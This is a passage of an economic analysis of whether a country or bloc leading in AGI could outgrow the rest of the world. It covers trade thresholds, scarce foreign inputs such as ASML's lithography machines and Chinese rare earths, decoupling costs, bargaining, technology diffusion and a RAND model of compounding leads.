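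Davidson argues that if countries trade extensively, each one's growth depends on the output of the whole group, so larger trading blocs grow faster, rather than larger countries. If the United States had 25% of world output and stopped trading, it would face a bloc three times its size, which would grow three times as fast. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. The United States and its allies together already have that much.

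The 50% threshold also matters for bargaining. A leader with more than half of world output would outgrow everyone else even without trade, so it can threaten to stop trading unless the terms let its share keep rising. Forethought doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could do the same, because its share would fall toward zero without trade. A deal that keeps everyone's share constant would also seem natural and fair.

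But the threshold applies only if size is the leader's sole advantage, which was not the case in the earlier examples of a leader that starts with a quarter of world output.

### How much growth it takes

A leader with just over half of world output will outgrow the rest eventually, but it may have to grow an enormous amount first. Call the leader's output L and that of the rest of the world R. Under Davidson's formula, 1/L and 1/R both fall by k every year, so the difference between them never changes. Setting L to 99 times R then shows how much the leader must grow from its starting size L0 to reach 99% of world output:

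multiple = 98 × R0/(L0 − R0)

If the leader starts with 60% of world output, its output has to grow 196-fold while the rest of the world's triples. If it starts with 51%, its output has to grow about 2,400-fold while the rest of the world's grows 25-fold.

Physical limits might stop the leader before then. Trammell and Korinek point out that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in step with output, the world would need up to 2.4% of that sunlight by the time the 60/40 leader reached 99%, and up to a quarter of it in the 51/49 case. An economy could get more from each unit of energy, but it could also run short of other things first.

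The required growth rates are also extreme. A leader that starts out growing 3% a year would be doubling its output every six weeks by the time it reached 99% of world output from a 60/40 split, and every three and a half days from a 51/49 split. Forethought thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible once technology nears its limits. The leader could still reach 99% if the maximum growth rate were lower. If growth could never exceed 28% a year, a leader starting from 60/40 would reach that limit about 17 years before the rest of the world, which is just enough time to reach 99%, although its output would have to multiply about 900 times.

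A limit on how much an economy can produce is different from a limit on how fast it can grow. If the leading economy stops growing because it has run out of resources or new inventions, the others can catch up. Forethought therefore considers such a lead temporary, unless the leader has used it to claim new resources, especially in space.

### What if the blocs share some of their growth?

Going it alone and merging into a single economy are two extremes. In between, each side's output adds something to the other's growth. Let b be how much a unit of foreign output contributes to growth, compared with a unit produced at home:

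leader's growth = k × (L + b × R)

growth of the rest of the world = k × (R + b × L)

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap in growth = k × (1 − b) × (L − R)

In this model, if b is 1 (complete sharing), both sides grow at the same rate, whatever their sizes. If b is less than 1, the larger side grows faster and its share keeps rising toward 100%, though partial sharing slows the divergence.

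It can slow it a great deal, though. The table shows how many times the leader's output has to multiply before it reaches 99% of world output:

| Starting split | No sharing (b = 0) | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 2,400 | 94,000 | 146 million |
| 60/40 | 196 | 1,600 | 114,000 |
| 75/25 | 49 | 205 | 3,600 |

At b = 0.5, a leader with 60% of world output would almost certainly reach physical limits first. Partial sharing may therefore be enough to stop a leader only moderately larger than the rest of the world, even though it never makes their growth rates equal.

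The leader and the rest of the world may also benefit unequally from each other's output. For example, the leader might buy whatever it needs abroad while keeping its best technology secret. Suppose a unit of foreign output contributes 0.8 times as much to the leader's growth as a unit made at home, but a unit of the leader's output contributes only 0.4 times as much to the rest of the world's growth as a unit of the rest's own output. The leader could then outgrow a united rest of the world from any share of world output above 25%, while continuing to trade.

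### What the 50% threshold assumes

The threshold would also be lower if the leader had better technology. Forethought notes that its example gives everyone the same AI at the same time. If k differs between the two sides, and they share nothing, the leader outgrows the rest of the world when its share is above

k of the rest of the world/(k of the leader + k of the rest of the world)

If the leader's k is twice as large, it needs a third of world output, and if it is three times as large, it needs a quarter. A country that leads in AI could therefore need well under half, while one that regulates AI heavily might need much more.

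The threshold also depends on how well the other countries cooperate. For example, a leader might produce 25 units of output, while three countries produce 20 each and one produces 15. If they all have the same technology and nobody trades, the leader grows fastest and eventually outgrows all of them, though its output must multiply about 1,300 times before it reaches 99% of total output. The others can prevent this by trading with one another, but each may also want to trade with the leader.

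A leading bloc also has to hold together. If 51 of 100 equal players form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Players who foresee this might refuse to join. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could reassure the members, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop parts of the economy from breaking away. Shared ideology seems to me the weaker safeguard, since allies who shared one have often quarrelled over money.

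Davidson's formula also treats output as a single quantity that always feeds back into growth. Real economies make many different things, and no country can make all the essential ones by itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes the related objection that gains from size in one part of an economy may not add up to gains for the whole. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but people eventually want hamburgers instead, and a better way of making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers.

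According to the same article, larger populations do not lead to faster growth in income per person. This is a serious problem for the idea that larger economies grow faster, but the standard explanation is that researchers everywhere use much the same stock of ideas, so a small country benefits from discoveries made in large ones. In the formula for partial sharing, b has been close to 1. An economy's size would start to matter only if AGI, or a deliberate effort at secrecy, kept the leader's discoveries from spreading.

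Even without any sharing, the advantage of size may be much weaker than Davidson's formula implies. In that formula, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the returns to research, and β equal to 1, it would grow at most about 25% faster. Starting from a 60/40 split, the leader's output would then have to grow about 21,000-fold to reach a 99% share, instead of 196-fold. Starting from 75/25, it would have to grow about 650-fold. A leader with a bare majority is therefore unlikely to reach 99% in practice unless it also has better technology.

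Finally, GDP may be a poor measure of what drives growth after AGI. Rents, restaurant meals and legal fees count toward GDP, but they do little to help build robots or power plants. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but only about a sixth of the world's manufactured goods and a seventh of its electricity. China produces nearly 30% of the manufactured goods and about a third of the electricity. But American companies own a large share of the world's AI chips, and chips may matter more at first.

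The share of world output produced by the United States and its allies also depends on the prices used to measure it. Advanced economies, most of them American allies, produce nearly 60% of world output at market exchange rates, but only about 40% if the same goods are valued at the same prices everywhere. If growth depends on physical quantities, the United States and its allies may not produce most of world output.

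### Could the United States reach 70%?

Davidson suggests that the United States could pass the threshold by itself if its output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world, as Britain's did. The same increase would take China from 20% to two thirds of world output.

Because Britain's rise took centuries, it is more informative to ask how long the United States would have to stay ahead. The table shows how many years it would need to reach half of world output, or the 73% that an eightfold rise would bring, with steady growth rates and unchanged relative prices:

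| American growth | Growth of the rest of the world | Years to 50% | Years to 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4 | 8 |
| 15% | 3% | 9 | 17 |
| 4% | 3% | 110 | 208 |

The first row assumes explosive growth, the second uses the growth rate from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and the third is close to what the experts in Karger and colleagues' survey expect if AI progress is rapid. If export prices fall as in the Armington model with σ = 4, each of these times is a third longer.

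So the United States could plausibly reach half of world output, but only if it grew very fast for several years while other countries largely did not. If other countries started growing just as fast after two years, its share would have risen from 25% to only about 36% by then.

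## Can the leader do without what only others supply?

Even a leader that outgrows all its customers needs chips, metals, energy and workers, and foreigners control some of them. When the leader's export prices fall, its imports become more expensive, but it can still buy them. A shortage of something it can neither make nor replace is more dangerous, because it could stop the leader's growth almost completely.

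How much a shortage hurts depends on the *input elasticity* (θ), which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. It is like σ, but applies to inputs such as machines and metals instead of different countries' goods.

Suppose the leader produces with its own capital and one foreign input, which each receive half of the income at first. With both quantities starting at 1, a standard formula for output is

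output = [½ × capital^((θ−1)/θ) + ½ × foreign input^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Now the leader's capital grows tenfold, while the supply of the foreign input stays the same:

| Input elasticity | Output, as a multiple of its starting level | Foreign input's share of income | Leader's own income, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 91% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 24% | 6.6 |

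(At θ = 1, output is the square root of capital times the foreign input.)

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can at most double, however much capital the leader adds. The leader's firms bid up the price of the scarce foreign input, so the leader ends up with a third of its original income. At an elasticity of 2, the added capital substitutes for much of the foreign input.

Few real inputs account for half of a country's costs, but even one with a small share of costs can become a problem. Suppose a leader with 25% of world output spends 1% of what it produces on a foreign input whose supply never grows. The input elasticity is 0.5, and the rest of the world's other output stays constant. The leader's share of world output peaks at about 71%, when its capital has grown 17-fold. By the time capital has grown 1,000-fold, the input's owners receive 91% of what the leader produces,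 and the leader's share of world output has fallen to 9%.

If the leader needs an input that only other countries supply, trade keeps it from outgrowing the world. But the input has to stay scarce, foreign and hard to replace while the leader's capital grows enormously.

### Which inputs do others control?

Most inputs have few substitutes, but many have more than one supplier. A car maker can't replace steel with chips, but it can usually buy steel from someone else. *What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of the German economy in which the input elasticity between materials from different industries is only 0.2, but σ between different countries' versions of the same product is 5 in the long run.

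Advanced chips are an exception. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes how they depend on a few companies and countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and Japan produces about 90% of two kinds of specialised chemicals that chip makers need. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, but forecasts put the American share of leading-edge production at only about 28% by 2032.

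China has a similar hold on several minerals. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Attinasi, Boeckelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the hidden costs of critical dependencies*, put China's share of refining at 73% for cobalt and 40% for lithium.

China and the United States already restrict exports that the other needs. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed licences to sell seven rare earths, including two that are critical for the magnets in electric cars and missiles. China announced much wider controls that October, but paused them after Presidents Xi and Trump met. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now lasts until 10 January 2027. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use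 item export control on strategic metals* (2026), China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but still bans sales for military use. Because these extensions are short, the threat of tighter controls remains.

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). It restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes (ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026).

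A large country depends less on others for energy, because it can usually build power plants on its own land. The main obstacle may be getting permission to build. CFR notes that some American states are resisting new data centres and that American companies are increasingly building them abroad as well. Chip making also needs helium, much of it from Qatar, and the war with Iran in early 2026 disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

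Human labour might be the largest foreign input at first. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one country, and Forethought expects American AI companies to earn a lot by directing them. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated robot factories could then double in number about once a year. If a leader started with ten million robots, each able to do one person's work, and doubled that number every year, it would have as many robots as the world has workers, roughly 3.6 billion, after about eight and a half years. So foreign workers would have something valuable to sell for several years, but not indefinitely.

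### Replacing a missing input

A sudden loss of cheap inputs can do a lot of damage. Attinasi and colleagues identified products in strategic industries that a country buys from very few foreign suppliers and can't easily make itself. Their list includes manganese, antibiotics and toasters. They then simulated a sudden halt to supplies from the rival geopolitical bloc. The missing products make up only 0.01% of the inputs used in American production and 0.07% in China, but the simulated percentage losses in final demand are around 20 times those shares.

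The total losses are still small, at 0.3% for the United States and 1.4% for China. Attinasi and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may be too low, because the model leaves out temporary factory shutdowns and may overstate how easily firms can replace very specialised inputs.

Firms often find replacements when they have to. Baqaee and colleagues describe what happened after China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Glass makers began recycling the cerium they used for polishing, and headphone makers stopped using rare earths, which they had chosen mainly for their low price. New suppliers took two years to enter the market, even though they had begun investing long before the embargo. The overall cost to Japan was fairly small, although the embargo may not have been fully effective.

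Baqaee and colleagues also looked at 16 raw materials that the European Union considers critical. Germany depended heavily on China for nine of them. It could find other suppliers for five, but had little chance of quickly replacing gallium, magnesium, rare earths and tungsten. A rare-earth deposit in Sweden might take 10 to 15 years to develop. But emergencies can shorten such delays. After Russia cut off gas supplies, Germany built its first terminal for liquefied natural gas in months instead of the usual six to eight years.

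These cases are only partly reassuring for a fast-growing leader. Japan and Germany had to replace a fixed amount of an input. If an economy grew at a continuous rate of 30% a year and its needs grew in step with output, it would need about 20 times as much of the input after ten years. It would have to keep finding new sources or learn to use much less per unit of output.

The Industrial Revolution shows that an economy can escape even a severe shortage in the long run. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on Britain after 1750, when land rents stayed nearly flat even though growth in population, wages and the capital stock would be expected to make land scarce and expensive. The article attributes this to coal, which replaced energy from wood, crops and animals, so the economy needed less land. Clark and colleagues' estimates suggest that imported food probably helped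 too, so Britain escaped its land shortage partly through technology and partly through trade.

China shows how slowly a country can become less dependent even when its government tries hard. In Attinasi and colleagues' simulations, the Chinese loss from a sudden halt to critical Western supplies fell from 2.1% in 1995 to 1.4% in 2023, a reduction of only a third in 28 years. Over the same period, the American loss rose from 0.08% to 0.32%. AGI could let a country replace foreign supplies much faster, but someone would still have to open the mines, build the factories and test the products.

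### What decoupling costs

A leader might choose to stop buying from foreign suppliers, or the suppliers might refuse to sell to it. Economists have studied this kind of deliberate cut in trade, called *decoupling*, mainly between China and the West. Baqaee and colleagues simulate a complete end to trade between the G7 countries and their allies on one side and China and Russia on the other. *The economic costs of supply chain decoupling* (Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier, 2025) simulates an end to trade in parts and materials between blocs. Both studies measure the loss as the fall in a country's total spending on consumption, investment and government.

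| What stops | Who loses | Short-run loss | Long-run loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trade between the Western and Chinese blocs | Germany | 5% | 1.3% | Baqaee and colleagues |
| The same | China | 7.8% | 2.1% | Baqaee and colleagues |
| The same | Russia | 21.5% | 4.9% | Baqaee and colleagues |
| Trade in parts and materials between Western and Chinese blocs | World | about 10% | about 2% | Attinasi and colleagues |
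| The same, in strategic industries only | World | 2.9% | 0.7% | Attinasi and colleagues |
| Trade in parts and materials between regional free-trade areas | World | 15.2% | 3.1% | Attinasi and colleagues |

Losses shrink over time because firms find other suppliers. Baqaee and colleagues assume that σ rises from 1.5 in the first few months to 2.5 after a year, 4 after three years and 5 in the long run, so the German loss falls from 5% at first to 3–4% over the first year and 1.3% in the long run. If the West takes three years to end the trade, it avoids the large initial loss, but the permanent loss stays the same.

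Losing every trading partner is far worse than losing one bloc. Germany would lose 9% in the long run if the European Union stopped trading with the rest of the world, and 31.8% if Germany stopped trading with every other country. The United States would lose only 0.5% in the long run from the split with China and Russia, partly because it could still trade with most of the world.

The smaller side generally loses more from a trade split. *Cutting through the Value Chain* estimates that a split between Russia and the United States with its allies would permanently lower real income by 9.7% in Russia but only 0.2% in the other countries. The European Union and China are more evenly matched, and a split between them would lower real income by 0.8% and 0.9% respectively. A leader that has already outgrown most of its partners would therefore be in a strong position, unless the partners control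 something it can't replace.

These estimates are for economies near their present size that grow at ordinary rates. They are of little use for judging a leader whose need for a scarce input doubles every couple of years, because the loss from doing without that input also keeps growing.

### Three paths

Davidson accepts that leaving its suppliers would cost a leader a lot at first. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips by itself. In Forethought's article, he compares three paths for a leader with more than half of world output:

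- With full trade, everyone keeps growing and the leader does not outgrow the rest of the world.
- After a sudden break, output falls on all sides, perhaps to a third of its earlier level. The leader still has more than half of what remains, and goes on to outgrow the others.
- With gradual decoupling, the leader's output never falls. It grows more slowly for a while, but still outgrows the others.

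Davidson finds gradual decoupling especially plausible, although the threat of leaving might already secure the terms the leader wants.

The threefold loss is an illustration, not an estimate. It is about twice Germany's modelled long-run loss from ending all trade, although a sudden shortage of chips could be much worse than anything in that model. The illustration also assumes that everyone loses equally. If only the leader's output fell to a third, the leader would need to start with more than 75% of world output to remain larger than the rest of the world.

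Davidson argues that fast growth makes even a large loss bearable, because the economy soon recovers. The arithmetic supports this if growth continues at its earlier rate:

| Leader's growth (continuous rate) | Time to recover from a 5% loss | Time to recover from a threefold loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.7 years | 37 years |
| 30% a year | 2 months | 3.7 years |
| Doubling every year | 4 weeks | 1.6 years |
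| Doubling every month | 2 days | 7 weeks |

But the break might also slow growth. In Davidson's own formula, if output falls to a third, so does the growth rate. A leader that has 60% of world output and is growing at 30% a year without help from others would normally reach 99% in about 3.3 years. If output fell to a third everywhere, the leader would need about 10 years, unless it could rebuild lost production faster than it normally grows.

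How much the leader loses from a break in trade depends on how long it takes to replace the missing inputs and how fast it would otherwise have grown. Suppose that replacing foreign chip-making machines takes two years and the leader's output stands still in the meantime. If it had been growing at a continuous rate of 30% a year, its output at the end is 45% lower than it would have been without the break. If it had been doubling every year, its output is 75% lower. The same delay therefore sets a fast-growing leader back more than a slow one. Fast growth keeps the loss small only if AI speeds up replacement about as much as it speeds up everything else.

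A gradual break is easier to bear. A leader growing at a continuous rate of 30% a year could spread a threefold loss evenly over ten years and still grow at about 19%. But other countries would see the break coming, and could find new customers or cut off supplies while the leader still needed them.

Even a temporary loss from giving up trade is worth bearing only if the leader cares about its position relative to others. Its people would be better off if trade continued, at least as long as trade doesn't endanger them. A government might still accept the loss if it wants to dominate others or fears that they will dominate it.

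### Who gets the gains?

If breaking off trade would leave both sides worse off, they have a reason to make a deal. How they divide the gains depends on their *fallbacks*, meaning what each could get without a deal. In the simplest theory, which the mathematician John Nash developed in 1950, each side gets its fallback plus half of the extra value that the deal creates.

For example, a leader and the only supplier of an essential machine might be able to create 100 units of value together:

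| Situation | Leader's fallback | Supplier's fallback | Leader gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader has only a slow way around the supplier | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| A rival would also buy the machine | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| The leader can soon build its own machine | 80 | 10 | 85 | 15 |

The supplier can bargain for a higher price if it has other customers, and the leader can bargain for a lower one if it has other ways to get the machine. These alternatives affect the price even if the two end up trading with each other.

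Bargaining as a single buyer would also help the leader in the two-input example at the start. At an input elasticity of 0.5, the leader's firms pay 91% of the income to the input's owners when they compete for it. But production requires both inputs, so if the firms bargain as one and the owners have no other buyer, neither side earns anything without a deal and each gets half. The leader's income then rises by 82% instead of falling by two thirds. A government might achieve this by making its companies buy jointly.

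Several indispensable suppliers could cost the leader much more than one would. Suppose four suppliers could each stop production and nobody had a fallback. If the leader and the four suppliers split the value equally, the leader would get only a fifth. The leader would have a strong reason to buy some of the suppliers or help their competitors get started.

In the forum discussion of his article, Davidson disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo about how strong ASML's position would be if an AI company developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) about six months before anyone else. Davidson thought it would be much more efficient for the company to work with ASML than to replace it. ASML could demand a large part of the profits, because it could instead wait six months and work with the runner-up.

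Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AI would find a way around an uncooperative ASML. The AI company could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay ASML's suppliers enough to sell to the AI company instead, and then build its own machines in less than six months. It might also persuade or bribe ASML's staff. Kokotajlo added that ASML is about the best example of a monopoly. Makers of robots and sellers of raw materials have more competitors, so they would find it harder to hold out together.

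Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since companies like ASML keep important knowledge on offline machines and in people's heads. He also expected that going through ASML's suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of the suppliers' output. But he conceded that ASML's position would be much weaker if the leading company could keep everyone else from developing superintelligence for years, because ASML would then gain nothing by waiting for another customer.

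Davidson seems right about the near term if the leading company has to obey the law. Theft and bribery are not trade, and a takeover of ASML would need the consent of the Dutch government, which can block foreign purchases of companies with sensitive technology. Poaching ASML's suppliers would mean dealing with several other specialised firms, including the German company Zeiss, which makes its mirrors, and a subsidiary in San Diego, which makes its light sources.

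Governments also influence which other customers ASML can fall back on. From 2019, the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to sell EUV machines to China. If the leader is American and the runner-up Chinese, ASML may not have the option of waiting to sell to the runner-up. A second American AI company would give ASML a better alternative.

Kokotajlo's argument gets stronger the longer the lead lasts. ASML can charge a lot if it saves the leader a year of work, but not if the leader could soon do without what it sells. While the leader still needs ASML, the company might ask for access to the leader's best AI instead of money, and use that AI to improve its own technology.

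## Does trade spread the leader's technology to everyone else?

If the leader paid suppliers like ASML in AI, its know-how would spread along with its goods. Know-how matters more for growth than goods do, because a country that learns to make robots can build as many as it can afford instead of importing each one.

Falling prices can keep growth rates from diverging, as in Acemoglu and Ventura's model, even if no economy copies another's technology. *Technological diffusion*, the spread of methods and designs from the economy that developed them to others, can also do this, and it doesn't require trade in goods. Engineers read foreign papers and change employers, and spies steal designs. *The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (Buera and Oberfield, 2020) describes an earlier model by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum in which ideas cross borders but goods don't. Trade can also happen without diffusion,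 if a leader sells goods that nobody else can work out how to make.

### Catching up by copying

Lucas (2007), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, fits the growth of open economies with one short formula:

follower's growth = 2% × (leader's income ÷ follower's income)^(2/3)

Income per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since the 19th century. A country with 30% of American income per person could grow by about 4.5% a year, with growth slowing toward 2% as it catches up.

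Lucas used data on 112 countries from 1960 to 2000 and kept the 39 that counted as open, which meant having moderate tariffs and not being socialist, among other things. The same curve fits both western Europe and the fast growers of East Asia, and it fits older data fairly well. The first countries to industrialise took more than 50 years to raise income per person from $2,000 to $4,000, but those that reached $2,000 after 1950 took only 10 to 20.

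This is good evidence for diffusion and weaker evidence that trade causes it. Lucas acknowledges that the theory has no explicit role for trade. Many of the closed economies were communist, so the data can't separate the effects of trade policy from those of central planning. Lucas still finds it hard to see how ideas could flow between countries without the contacts that trade brings.

For a leader with AGI, the crucial number is the 2%, because it stands for two different things: how fast the leader grows and how fast others copy. The data can't tell these apart, since the leaders have always grown at about 2%. Suppose the leader's growth jumps to 30%:

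- If copying speeds up in proportion, the 2% in the formula becomes 30%. Anyone behind the leader then grows faster than the leader does, and nobody outgrows the world.
- If copying stays as slow as before, followers grow as fast as the leader only once its income per person is 58 times theirs, because 2% × 58^(2/3) is 30%. Starting from equal incomes, the gap would reach 12-fold in ten years.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if its output per person were 58 times everyone else's, it would produce about 70% of world output. Exponents from 0.5 to 0.83 fit Lucas's data about equally well, and they give American shares ranging from 90% down to 52%. Even if other countries copy technology no faster than they did in the past, the leader's share might therefore stay well below 99%.

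But that conclusion requires countries to grow by 30% a year just by copying, several times faster than any country has managed. The formula already fails for very poor countries. Indonesia and Thailand were open in 1960 but grew much more slowly than it predicts. Lucas's explanation is that hardly anyone in a poor farming society can use advanced technology. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) similarly argues that AI can spread widely without making countries equally productive, because productivity depends on the capacity to use it. A country 58 times poorer than the leader might be too far behind to use much of what it could copy.

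### Learning from imports

Buera and Oberfield build trade into the process. In their model, a new idea combines a producer's own inspiration with an insight from someone else's product. Producers can get these insights from the firms that sell to their country, so a country's imports determine whom it learns from. The *strength of diffusion*, written d here, measures how much the quality of the insight matters:

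yearly gain in knowledge is proportional to (number of new ideas) × (sum over all sellers' countries of [share of spending]^(1−d) × [that country's knowledge]^d)

The same insights add proportionally more to a small stock of knowledge, so a country that is technologically behind advances faster in percentage terms. In the preferred version of the model, the gains from trade are more than twice as large as they would be if knowledge did not spread between countries. The model accounts for over a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan between 1962 and 2000.

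*The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (Buera and Oberfield, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, also looked at a closed country that opens to trade. The country catches up faster if its producers learn from foreign sellers than if they learn only from other firms at home.

The formula implies that ordinary trade barriers are poor at stopping diffusion. If d is one half and the followers cut the leader's share of their spending by 99%, they still learn a tenth as much from the leader as before. This is because only the most productive foreign firms can overcome high barriers, and followers have the most to learn from those firms.

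But diffusion alone may not equalise growth rates in this model. Suppose d is one half and productivity grows by 3% a year everywhere until AI researchers speed up the leader's flow of new ideas, raising its growth to 30%. If the flow of ideas elsewhere develops as before, the followers' growth eventually rises to 16.5%, of which 15 points come from the leader's knowledge. The gap in growth rates shrinks from 27 points to 13.5. At unchanged prices, a 13.5-point gap would take the leader from 25% of world output to 99% in about 42 years, compared with 21 years for a 27-point gap.

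In Buera and Oberfield's model, the gap stays open because advanced ideas are harder to improve on, so followers need ever more research of their own to keep up. In Lucas's formula, followers can keep up without increasing their research. To match the leader's growth in Buera and Oberfield's model, followers would need a flow of ideas that grows as fast as the leader's, which probably means having AI researchers too.

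### Why companies would sell AI abroad

Tom Davidson expects AI to spread widely by default. After AGI, American companies would have an enormous supply of AI labour. This labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human hands, most of which are outside the United States. Competing AI companies would therefore sell their services to, for example, German factories and show their workers how to build better robots. Those robots would build the next generation of robots in the same places, so production would remain spread across the world.

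The buyer's country would also learn something about the technology from each sale. The seller gets paid for the product, but not for what other German firms learn from it, so private companies would sell more than a government trying to outgrow the world would want. To prevent this, the government would have to block many profitable sales and make its own people poorer for a while. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world with a large, well-coordinated effort of this kind, but is unsure whether it would make one.

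Even a small disclosure can help competitors. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the method secret but published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it reasoned. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later.

### How fast can others copy?

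Daniel Kokotajlo's main objection is that people can copy technology only at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, German engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart, understand it and build a factory to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because few people would know the secrets once AI did the research.

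Davidson replied that the German engineers would have AI too. Copying a product should be no harder than inventing it, since the copier starts with more clues, so AI should speed up both.

Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but doubted that others would have it in time. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, the leader's AI is making progress 100 times as fast as people would when the AI of a project six months behind is still not as good as the best human researchers. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead in such a scenario might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying could then be too slow.

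Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen after that. Davidson expects AI software to stop improving at some point, after which others would soon have nearly equal AI. If robots and factories still needed years to multiply, the others would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would own more than half of the machines that matter by then.

So the length of the delay matters only in relation to how fast the leader grows. Suppose the leader again starts with 25% of world output. The others grow at 3% a year until they have copied its technology, and from then on they grow as fast as it does:

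| Leader's growth | Leader's final share after a six-month delay | Leader's final share after a two-year delay | Delay needed for a 99% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 28% | 36% | 21 years |
| Doubling every year | 32% | 56% | 8.6 years |
| Doubling every month | 95% | more than 99.99% | 8 months |

A six-month lead gives little advantage if output grows 30% a year, or even if it doubles every year. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. Kokotajlo's conclusion requires doubling times of a few months at most, or a much longer lead. He might be right about the speed of copying and still be wrong that a short lead is enough.

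### Where output is made, and who owns it

Even if the technology spreads, the leader's companies may own the factories that use it. Davidson points out that robots built in Germany count toward German output, and that the German government can tax the profits, whoever owns the factory. Kokotajlo answers that Europeans built railways, mines and plantations all over Africa, India and the Americas without making the local people the winners.

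Suppose a factory in Germany belongs to an American AI company and produces 100 units of value a year. German workers and suppliers get 30, the owner's profit is 70, and Germany taxes profits at 30%:

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 0 |
| Income before tax | 30 | 70 |
| Income after German tax | 51 | 49 |

The company can change these numbers through its accounts. If it charges the factory 60 for the use of its AI, that fee counts as an American export. German output then falls to 40, American output rises to 60, and Germany can tax a profit of only 10, even though the factory and its robots are the same as before. Ireland, where American companies book large profits, already publishes a separate measure of national income that leaves out much of this activity and is little more than half of Irish GDP.

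Who owns the machines now also affects who will own the next generation. If machines earn 30% a year and the American owners reinvest everything, their holdings grow by 30% a year. A 50% tax on those earnings would cut this growth to 15% and give the host government money to buy machines of its own. Host countries could claim a large part of the gains if the owners can't shift their profits elsewhere or withhold the AI that runs the factories.

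### A model of two competing blocs

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) has the most detailed model of how a lead in AGI might grow or fade. The title refers to a lead whose effects widen it further, until others can't catch up. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so it is zero when the leader and follower are equal.

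change in technology gap = head start + technology feedback × technology gap + learning × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = head start + uptake × technology gap + deployment feedback × deployment gap − bottleneck × (deployment gap − hardware gap)

change in hardware gap = head start + reinvestment × income gap + hardware feedback × hardware gap

The head starts are temporary. Negative feedback makes a gap fade, as when others copy the leader. Deployment and hardware feedback are always negative, but technology feedback can be positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than others can copy it. The bottleneck term applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. The leader then learns only from the AI it runs.

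Sytsma distinguishes four cases:

| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds fast | The lead widens if better AI leads to wider use, and wider use to better AI, faster than copying closes the gaps | The lead can still widen if the leader spends its extra income on hardware and learns from using it |
| Investment responds slowly | The same condition applies, but incomes diverge later | The same loop operates with delays, and there is no simple condition |

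In the first case, with negative technology feedback, the lead can widen even while others are copying. This happens if learning × uptake is larger than technology feedback × deployment feedback. For example, if the technology gap would fade by 15% a year and the deployment gap by 20%, the product of the two feedbacks is 0.03. Learning and uptake of 0.2 each would then widen the lead, because their product is 0.04.

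Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over 20 years. The runs cover four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment. The leader's early advantage eventually fades in only 20% to 24% of them. The table shows how often its income per person reaches 100 times the follower's:

| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
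|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

(A 100-fold gap in income per person gives the leader 99% of output if both sides have equally many people. With 4% of the people, it would have 81%.)

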